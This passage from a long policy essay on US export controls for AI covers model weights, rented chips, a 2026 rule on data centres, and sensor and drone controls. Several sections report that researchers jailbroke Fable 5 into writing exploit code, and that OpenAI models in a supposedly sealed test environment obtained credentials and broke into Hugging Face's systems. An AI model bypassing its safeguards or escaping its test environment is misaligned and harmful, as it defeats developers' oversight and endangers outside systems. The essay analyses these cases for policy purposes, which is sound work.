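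BIS can still restrict weights through end-use controls or a letter to a particular company. But nobody has seen how a general licence rule for weights works in practice, so both supporters and critics rely heavily on an older attempt to control software.

### The encryption precedent

When the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, the rules proved hard to apply to software that anyone could copy. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. The Customs Service investigated him for about three years as a possible arms exporter and closed the case in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which could be exported without the licence required for the program on a disk. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed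 code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, but the State Department told him that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, in the case usually known as *Bernstein v. United States*. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

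President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that by then the controls were bad for American competitiveness and for the security of internet users abroad, and that there was little evidence they achieved their aims. In January 2000 Commerce let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying the government, and let companies sell most retail encryption products abroad after a single review. Because the rules had changed, the appeals court never gave a final answer on whether the old ones were constitutional.

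Model weights are like programs in one important respect, since a weights file can be copied just as perfectly and easily. Woodward and Rogoyski add that researchers take their knowledge with them when they move abroad, so a country can lose its advantage even if no file leaves.

The differences between model weights and encryption are just as important. A competent programmer in the 1990s could write strong encryption from published papers, and foreign firms were already selling it. Reproducing a leading model's weights from a paper describing it requires doing the training again. The government was also trying to stop publication in the 1990s, and Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP. By contrast, 4E091 would mostly have regulated companies that didn't want to publish, because the developers of the strongest closed models keep the weights secret and have a commercial reason to go on doing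 so.

The legal position differs too. Clinton's 1996 order justified controls on encryption software by what the software did, regardless of any information it might convey. The judges who sided with Bernstein were unconvinced, partly because cryptographers exchange ideas by reading each other's source code. Nobody reads weights that way. Printed like PGP, with two characters for each byte, the Kimi K3 file would fill nearly four million 500-page volumes, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. The government would therefore have a better argument for treating weights as a working tool. A developer who wanted to publish them could still raise the First Amendment, and it isn't clear how a court would rule. BIS avoided that lawsuit by leaving out open weights. The encryption dispute is mainly a reason for caution about licensing what people want to publish, and is much less relevant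 to files that their owners are already trying to keep secret.

### Models that others publish

The more serious objection is that American law can't stop a foreign company from publishing its weights. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are all Chinese open-weight models. BIS's claim over foreign-made weights wouldn't have helped, because it covered only closed models. Extending it to open ones would have meant stopping a Chinese company from posting a file on the internet. New open models also spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

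Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make matters worse. Most countries can't train a leading model. A 2024 count he cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised processors that AI needs. For countries without these resources, downloading someone else's model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign provider can't switch off. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation, leaving officials less able to see what they are doing.

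His evidence for this is suggestive at best. He points to a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. That shows that people get round bans when the tools are easy to reach in a browser, but these employees were using public services and hadn't lost access to weights. He also notes that free programs such as Ollama now run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them. This is good evidence that a ban on small open models would be nearly impossible to enforce, but it has less bearing on a model with trillions of parameters, which needs a rack of expensive chips.

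Gomes also thinks that restricting weights misses the real danger, which is the ability to retrain a model, whoever holds the file. The experiment with ten examples worked on Llama 2, which anyone can download, and also on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and let customers retrain. But OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers submit, refuse the job and close the account, and nobody can do that to a person retraining a downloaded copy. The experiment shows that hosted models need better checks on retraining, but it doesn't show that hosting a model is as risky as releasing it.

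Gomes prefers to build the safeguards into the chips. One proposal, called FlexHEG, would add a secure processor inside a tamper-proof casing, so that a chip could prove how it had been used without revealing the user's data. Gomes would begin with three rules: chips would keep signed records of large training runs, check in with an authority at regular intervals, and run the most capable models only as approved, individually identified copies. The last rule is a control on weights, enforced by hardware instead of a licence, and a chip that enforced it would not run a stolen file. But older chips still would, and Gomes accepts that they would stay in service for years. His scheme also needs chipmakers to cooperate and governments to agree on who sets the rules, so it can't replace export controls on weights soon.

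Supporters of weights controls can accept most of the objection about open models and still defend controls on the strongest models, which are closed and made by few companies. A joint British and American government assessment in July 2026 found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Guarding the weights of those leading models keeps rivals from using them for as long as the gap lasts. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the gap as real but narrowing. They also point out that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future models, for instance if somebody used one against Chinese interests. That might end the supply of open weights that makes the controls look pointless.

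Even the narrow policy could drive some customers away. A bank in São Paulo that wanted to run an American model on its own servers would probably have been refused under 4E091, but it could have downloaded Kimi K3 instead. American companies could still have served the bank from their own data centres, but Washington could then have cut it off, which is the dependence that Gomes worries about. The size of the loss depends on how many customers insist on holding the weights themselves. Companies that see a future in that market want more American open models. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August arguing that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on one leading model.

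The Trump administration has so far leaned the same way. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the administration's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release exempted open-weight models, although officials told companies in August that they were considering including them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the final version apparently kept the exemption, and says this may be a sign that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

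### A licence or a lock

A licence requirement is poorly suited to guarding a few secret files. It governs transfers that the owner wants to make, such as copying a model to a data centre in another country or handing it to a foreign partner, so it does little to stop theft. The 2025 rule addressed theft through specific security conditions attached to its exception for trusted countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions required a company to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. An independent assessor had to certify the facility every year against the standard that cloud providers must meet to hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude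 people who had worked for the Chinese government or military, and look more closely at those who had worked for Chinese firms.

One condition limited how fast data could leave. The company had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send for its normal purpose, and cap it at that rate. If the weights could still leak through a connection within six months at that rate, the company had to narrow it to a tightly defined interface that did only a particular job, such as answering prompts. For a 2.8-terabyte file, six months works out at about 180 kilobytes a second, roughly one seven-hundredth of the speed of a one-gigabit line. A cap at that level would stretch a theft that takes six hours on such a line to six months, giving the company time to notice. But a popular model would exceed the cap in normal use. If each customer receives about 400 characters of text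 a second, 450 customers at once would reach it, so large services would usually have needed the narrow interface.

These security conditions applied only to weights that a company held abroad under the exception, and to companies that sought BIS's approval for overseas data centres. A developer that kept its model in California and sought neither the exception nor approval had no security duty under the rule, although a stolen copy would be just as useful to a rival. Export law regulates transfers, so it reaches a company's own servers only when the company wants an exception or approval from BIS. A general duty to secure weights at home would probably require an act of Congress.

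Unlike a licence, a duty to secure model weights would cover theft, and officials wouldn't have to judge each foreign customer or decide which countries to trust. It would also be less likely to push buyers towards Chinese models, since a developer could sell to anyone who met the same security standard. Its weakness is that it wouldn't limit willing transfers. A company could meet every requirement and still send the weights to a customer in a country that Washington distrusts, so a government worried about such sales would also need a licence rule. That rule could be much simpler if it covered only the embargoed countries and their companies, and left the rest of the world to the security standard.

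Companies' ability to keep the files safe is less certain than the supporters' argument assumes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running in a test environment that the company believed was sealed, had obtained credentials and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the company for not isolating the test adequately. Even if no one stole any weights, the incident shows that one of the best-funded developers was wrong about which of its systems could reach outsiders. That is a reason to have outside assessors check the security, as the 2025 rule would have required. No company ever had to meet the rule's security conditions for weights, which were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after Commerce announced that it was dropping the rule. Because 4E091 has been removed, those conditions no longer apply to anything.

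## The case for controlling access to rented chips and running models

Companies that rent out chips or run AI models can serve customers all over the world while keeping the chips and model weights themselves. The case for access controls rests on this arrangement. Once a chip or a weights file has gone abroad, the government that licensed the export has to trust the buyer. But a provider that serves customers over a network can see how much each of them uses, refuse some kinds of work and close an account the same day.

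*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, compares exporting chips with renting them out. A licence to ship a chip is a single decision that holds for as long as the hardware works, and the owner may resell the chip or put it to a different use. With rented chips, the paper argues, a regulator can control how much computing a customer gets and suspend it at any time. A cloud company could, for example, rent a foreign university fifty chips for a month but turn down a request for ten thousand. An official deciding on a shipment has to guess what the university, or whoever ends up with its chips, will be doing in three years. The limits on resale that BIS attached to H200 sales in China would also be much easier to enforce on cloud customers, because they never have a chip to resell.

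Cutting off a customer's access does more to stop them running a model than to stop them training one. A customer who rents chips to train a model keeps the weights, so the provider has to notice the problem before training ends. A customer who uses a model hosted by another company receives only its answers and needs continued access to get more. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* accordingly predicts that American control will be strongest where an American company still hosts the model, and weakest once the technology or expertise has spread.

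### Renting as a service

When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, it sends a program and data over the network and gets results back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS regarded this as a service, and its regulations cover only goods, software and technology. It had taken the same view of cloud software in its advisory opinions, and according to Harvard Law Review, a 2016 rule supported that view. Under that rule, BIS counts technology as released only if the recipient actually learns something about it, not if they merely could have. BIS could therefore block the sale of H100s to a Chinese company but had no clear power to stop the company from using them over the internet.

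Other American laws do cover services. Harvard Law Review points out that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from restriction, and the Treasury has no equivalent of BIS's is-informed letter. A government can therefore forbid a cloud service if its legislature says so, but this example gives BIS little help under its own statute.

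### Proposals to close the gap

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal also included an exemption for companies with an approved programme for deterring abuse, and special measures against particular foreign countries and persons (Steptoe, 2024). These rules would have applied to data centres inside the United States, where a licence on exported chips has no effect. A front company can pass an identity check, but a provider that knows its customers may still spot one large job hidden among many accounts.

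This was still a proposal when Steptoe described it in July 2024. Two years later, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill therefore relies on companies volunteering to report their own paying customers.

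The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access as well as exports, a power it now lacks. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under American jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also have determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill by saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to none, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 to 22, according to Capitol Releases.

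Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text covers any foreign person. His description better fits the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced that December. According to Congress Docket, the Senate bill is limited to governments, organisations and people from listed countries, such as China, and to cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computing. A Chinese company renting H100s could need a licence under either bill. A Canadian using an American chatbot might need one under the House bill, if the Secretary found a serious enough risk, but apparently not under the Senate's.

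The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*), and Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then used its existing powers to attach the licence requirement to the chips rather than to their rental. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. BIS presents the new restriction as a logical extension of its existing requirement for a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad.

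A company in Chile that ordered 3,000 H100s for a data centre could rent about a quarter of them to Chinese customers and stay under the rule's limit of about 760. Computing that reaches a Chinese company through a reseller counts towards the total. If the seller has "knowledge" that the site will go over the limit, it needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on case by case. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. In practice, that gives foreign data centres much the same duty that Commerce proposed for American cloud companies in 2024.

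Morrison Foerster explains that the limit covers all "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator can't get two allowances by splitting one system between two buildings. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The obligation also continues after the sale. Suppose the Santiago data centre opens with only local customers, and two years later a Chinese AI developer asks to rent 1,000 chips. The operator then needs a licence itself, because BIS regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", even if the item never moves. The duty applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server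 doesn't remove the requirement. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content usually falls outside the regulations, but this control has no such allowance.

A cluster at the threshold of 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, is far too small to train a leading model. At peak, it would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but clusters do much less in practice. At 40 per cent of peak, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. To finish the run in 90 days, a developer would need the full allowance at about 43 data centres. The sites would have to exchange data constantly, so they would probably count as linked.

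The rule leaves room for smaller training runs. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. An H800 has the same processing performance as an H100, so 760 H100s could supply those hours in about five months. The same chips could do the computation behind AlphaFold 2 in less than four days. The rule should therefore keep a Chinese developer from training the largest models on rented chips, but not from repeating DeepSeek's work.

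The limit is also easier to avoid when the customer only wants to run a model. Copies of a model that answer different users don't need to work together, so a company could spread them across 7,600 chips in ten unlinked data centres without any site crossing the threshold. BIS's stated aim covers both training and running advanced models, but the rule is weaker against running them.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it thinks they don't pose the same threat, so a Chinese shopping app can keep renting chips abroad to run one. The exemption is hard to enforce because the same chips can also train a language model. The operator has to trust what the customer says it is running or inspect the work, and customers often encrypt their data or insist that the operator not look. A limit on the number of chips is much easier to check than a limit on what they are used for.

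Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The main penalty is therefore losing future chip shipments, which matters much more to a growing cloud company than to one that already has all the hardware it wants. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Comments are open until 19 January, so BIS may still revise the threshold or the definition of linked sites.

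### Eighteen days in June

The United States has used export controls to cut off access to a running model only once. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces the dispute to April 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a group of selected companies and agencies called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was available to anyone.

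Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' findings, and Anthropic received Commerce's letter at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

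Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A week later Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), which allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Mayer Brown notes that it exempted the partners' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while the safer Fable 5 stayed off. This makes some sense, because Commerce knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas nobody could know who would be using a public chatbot.

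Lutnick withdrew the requirement altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it released these and future models, and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models for testing, and computing power for research.

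The episode supports the claim that a provider keeps control of the models it serves. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Over the next two weeks it trained a new filter, which by its account stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and every user got the filter at once. Nobody could have done either to weights that people had already downloaded. But the people the order was meant to protect also lost the model. The shutdown angered Europeans, and CEPA argues that it also hurt cyber defenders.

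### Whether Commerce had good reason

The letter rested on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is the end-use control aimed at military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second provision, but it knows of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. Once Commerce lifted the order, Legion's lawsuit had nothing left to block, so the courts may never rule on whether the order was lawful. The encryption litigation ended in much the same way.

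The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of hacking. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a technique that gets past them may not produce anything dangerous. Anthropic says this is true of Amazon's technique. It found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the order only blocked China's access to capabilities that a Chinese company was already offering.

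Rozenshtein summarises a very different account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government imposed the control only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also says the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though he leaves open that it was misguided or disproportionate. The public evidence favours Anthropic, since the company named the models it had tested and the government published nothing. Anthropic also says that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. It also shows only what one technique produced, and a determined attacker might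 have taken that technique further.

Nobody outside the government could judge the decision, because Commerce had published no criteria for it. Just Security argued in June that Commerce should say what threat it saw, what would remove it and whether other companies' models had the same problem. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, objects that every model has flaws that need patching, so the government could switch off any of them at any time. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Washington has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies for those it finds.

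These are strong objections to what Commerce did in June, but a better rule could meet most of them. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating a "jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
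- how easily someone could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A government could adopt a scale like this and announce in advance how it would respond to each score. Companies shouldn't write the scale alone, because they have an obvious interest in a lenient one. Mayer Brown suggests instead that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, so that all developers would know which features it controls.

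Access controls also allow milder remedies than a shutdown. A provider can block one kind of request or restrict a model to customers it has checked, and the June dispute ended with Anthropic doing both. If Sacks is right, the government first asked for a fix and turned to a licence requirement only when the company refused. A law could set out that sequence, with deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute lays down a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to supply the framework.

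### Controlling the answers

A government could also control what a model produces instead of access to it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already does this. The Commerce Department's regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data about weapons. Both apply regardless of who or what produced the information, so a missile guidance schematic is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot drew it.

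The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the arms regulations, asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapon on the government's munitions list. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get round the safeguards. They didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests provide little evidence of how useful the information would be to a weapons designer.

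This theory avoids the main legal weakness of the June letter, because a user who receives an answer has clearly received something. But it doesn't fix the letter. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce applied the licence requirement to the models without naming any controlled answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access.

Applying the theory to a service with millions of users would be very hard. The exporter would probably be the company that runs the model, since the user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The usual exemption for published information wouldn't always protect the company, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something no publication contains, and an answer sent to one person isn't a publication.

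Deciding whether a piece of technical information is controlled can take an expert several hours, and the result depends on who receives it. The same text may need no licence to send to a Canadian in Canada but be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. A model has to answer in seconds and has only the user's word for who they are. If a developer blocked everything that might be controlled, its model would become useless for much of engineering, and customers could switch to Chinese models without those restrictions.

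The Law Reform Institute proposes concentrating controls on the most sensitive subjects and demanding less elsewhere. It also wants officials to consider whether foreign models give the same answers before restricting American ones. This approach seems the most workable form of output control. Developers already block some subjects with classifiers, and the government could say which weapons subjects matter most and test whether the blocks work. The tests would have to continue for as long as the model was on sale, because users keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

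The problem is easier to manage for a developer's own staff. Foreign employees may use internal models that lack the public version's safeguards, and giving one of them an answer that contains controlled information could be a deemed export. Universities and defence companies already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access logs and regular audits. An AI company could do the same without excluding its foreign researchers.

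### Sorting users and watching them

A provider that blocks a subject for everyone doesn't need to know users' nationalities. But the block also stops people with good reasons to ask about it, such as a hospital's security team looking for holes in its own software. The provider has to establish who these people are before it can exempt them.

Nationality is a poor basis for controlling access. A provider can see a user's internet address and payment card, but neither shows citizenship, and users can disguise both. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. Asking hundreds of millions of people for passports would be slow and intrusive, and Chinese intelligence officers could presumably use someone else's easily.

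The November rule avoids this because it depends on where a customer's company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A provider can research that for a few hundred large customers, though not for millions of individuals. The June exemptions used a list of named organisations and covered all their employees, whatever their nationality. The same approach could apply to running models generally. The public would get a version with strong blocks on dangerous subjects, and vetted organisations would get the full one. This would be easy to run because the list is short. But someone has to choose the list, and a small foreign company with a real need to defend itself may wait a long time to get on it.

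Privacy is a harder problem for models than for chips. A cloud company can count the chips a customer uses without looking at the customer's data, but catching people who misuse a model requires examining what they write. Some attacks show up only as a pattern over many requests, so the company also has to keep records for a time. Anthropic began holding Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get past the safeguards, and acknowledged that the change put it at a real disadvantage with customers.

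Defenders of storing and screening prompts argue that classifiers do the screening, so staff have no reason to read most conversations, and that a fixed limit on storage keeps the intrusion small. That may satisfy an American user, but a French engineering company has more to worry about, because its prompts may contain its designs, and the American company that stores them has promised to report malicious activity to the American government. Publishing what counts as malicious and which agencies receive the reports would help. Letting vetted customers keep their own records and open them to an auditor would also help, though a customer intent on misuse could then tamper with the records.

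## The case for controlling sensors and the platforms that carry them

Controls on chips, weights and access to models do little to restrict weapons whose AI is small enough to train on ordinary hardware and runs on board. Gupta and Reddie give two examples. Ukrainian forces use networks with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training networks to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

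A neural network that identifies targets for a weapon needs images, and the weapon needs a way to reach its target. Good infrared detectors, radars and long-range drones are difficult to make, and governments were licensing their export long before anyone worried about AI. A government could therefore control this hardware instead of the software, without needing a new legal theory.

Hardly anyone argues in print that sensors should be the main target of AI export controls, so the case has to draw on existing practice and on critics of chip controls. Gupta and Reddie are the most useful of these critics because they argue that the AI to worry about is the kind that lets a cheap drone destroy an expensive ship or tank. But they want the government to test what AI systems can do, and they don't propose sensor controls.

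### Pixels and frame rates

A thermal camera forms its image on a focal plane array, a grid of detectors that each supply one pixel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) describes two kinds of detector. Cooled detectors convert infrared photons directly into an electrical signal and usually need a small refrigeration unit, because their own heat would otherwise swamp the signal. Uncooled detectors work near room temperature and measure how much incoming radiation heats each element. Cameras that use them are less sensitive but smaller and cheaper, so small drones generally carry them.

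The number of pixels in a camera affects how far away software can recognise something. If a camera has a 24-degree field of view and is 320 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.3 metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a four-metre car is three pixels long. With 640 pixels across the same field of view, the car is six pixels long, and the software can work with roughly as much detail at two kilometres as the smaller camera gave it at one. Frame rate affects steering, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about three metres between images at 9 frames a second, but less than half a metre at 60.

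BIS builds its licence requirements on these two numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) contains the version that took effect in March 2024. In outline, for uncooled equipment:

| Item | Where a sale needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Detector array sold on its own | Everywhere except Canada |
| Camera with more than 111,000 pixels, or faster than 60 frames a second | Everywhere except Canada, with some exemptions |
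| Camera within both limits | Most countries outside a group of some three dozen allies |
| Camera at 9 frames a second or slower | Mainly sales to military users outside close allies, or to foreign makers of military equipment |

A common array of 384 by 288 pixels has 110,592 pixels, just under the limit. The Department of Energy lists a $1,499 thermal monocular, of the sort hunters use, and a $6,000 camera core with 640 by 512 pixels. The core has about three times as many pixels as the limit allows, so it falls into the stricter group.

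Makers can limit a camera's frame rate in software, but a user might remove the limit, so BIS also requires a licence for software that can raise the rate above 9 frames a second. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, cameras built into ordinary cars are exempt if they have an active mechanism that stops them working when removed from the vehicle. This hardware lock, much like the one Gomes wants in AI chips, has been in the regulations for years.

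A foreign weapon can also need an American licence because of the camera inside it. Since 2009 BIS has claimed jurisdiction over military equipment made abroad if it contains one of these cameras, however small the American share of its value. If a European company puts an American thermal camera in an attack drone, it generally needs permission from Washington to sell the drone to a third country. That gives the United States some control over the whole weapon, but also gives the European company a good reason to buy its camera elsewhere.

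### Two lists and no clear line between them

The State Department licenses equipment on the US Munitions List, under stricter rules, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use equipment. In 2012 most uncooled detector arrays were on the munitions list, while the cameras containing them were split between State and Commerce. Some manufacturers told BIS that they had exported only hundreds of arrays in four years because foreign customers avoided anything on the munitions list.

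Technical thresholds have not separated military equipment from civil equipment. The State Department tried to write some when it revised the list, as its notice in the Federal Register (2016) explains. It published a first proposal in May 2015, and comments from 120 parties convinced officials that civil products already met the proposed thresholds. State therefore based the classification of seven kinds of equipment on the customers they were designed for. If documents from the time of development show that the maker also had civil customers in mind, the item can fall under BIS's controls instead. If no such documents exist and a military customer uses the item, it counts as a munition. Officials called this the "second best option" and admitted that they couldn't yet find objective criteria.

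The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had run into the same problem in 2012, when it surveyed 45 makers and sellers of night-vision equipment. Among uncooled cameras with 111,000 pixels or fewer, the firms offered 27 models that they sold only for military use and 232 that they also sold to civilians. Above 310,000 pixels, they offered two military-only models and three that they also sold to civilians. BIS concluded that array size, the number of pixels, "is not an indication of military application".

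Optics explain part of this. A longer lens that halves the 320-pixel camera's field of view lets it put six pixels on that distant car, as the larger camera does, though it then captures less of the landscape. The survey evidence is weaker than BIS's conclusion suggests, because the firms classified their own products and only 12 of them made both kinds. They did name some real differences, such as weapon mounts, tougher packaging and higher frame rates, but a buyer could add a mount or a case to a civil camera in a workshop.

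This is a serious weakness in a policy aimed at AI. A chip's TPP is a crude measure of its usefulness to an AI developer, but it at least ranks chips in a sensible order. The figure on a thermal camera's specification sheet doesn't distinguish a camera on a weapon from one on a fire engine, so BIS has to judge by the buyer, as it does with ordinary chips.

### Drones, radars and satellites

The main limits on drone exports come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that seven governments made in 1987 and that now has 35 members. Category I, the strictest group, covers drones and missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members have agreed to refuse nearly all such exports. Drones with the same range but a smaller payload fall into Category II, where each government decides case by case.

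These limits arose from concern about nuclear warheads, and they fit AI-guided weapons badly. The Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms for well over a thousand kilometres, which puts it in Category II, and Iran never joined the regime anyway. The small quadcopters that both sides fly in Ukraine have a range of perhaps 20 kilometres and fall outside the regime. The separate dual-use list covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with gusty wind. Quadcopters carrying explosives usually fly for less than half an hour.

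The United States has loosened its export rules for the large drones that the regime covers. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, and in September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft. Both changes made it easier for American manufacturers to compete with Chinese exporters, who had never been bound by the limits.

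The radar controls are better targeted because they describe functions. The dual-use list covers radars that can work in synthetic aperture mode, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. It also covers radars that steer their beams electronically. It excludes weather radar and civilian car radar. A carmaker can therefore buy millions of sensors without a licence, and the exemption does little harm as long as car radars remain poor at finding distant targets.

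The width of an imaging satellite's main mirror is a useful threshold for export controls because it limits how much detail the satellite can see. The finest detail a telescope can make out on the ground is about 1.22 × the wavelength of light × the satellite's altitude ÷ the mirror's width. In visible light, a half-metre mirror resolves about 0.7 metres from 500 kilometres up. Under a rule that took effect in January 2017, the State Department kept control of satellites with mirrors wider than half a metre and left most of those with smaller mirrors to BIS. Changing the lens does not avoid the limit, because a sharper picture from the same height needs a wider mirror.

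But a military that wants satellite images can buy them. The National Research Council's *Seeing Photons* (2010) noted that the commercial satellite GeoEye-1 already had a resolution of 41 centimetres and was challenging military capabilities. When images are for sale, the control that matters is over customers' accounts. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukrainian users' access to an American programme that supplies commercial satellite images, without restricting the satellites themselves.

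### The control on imagery software

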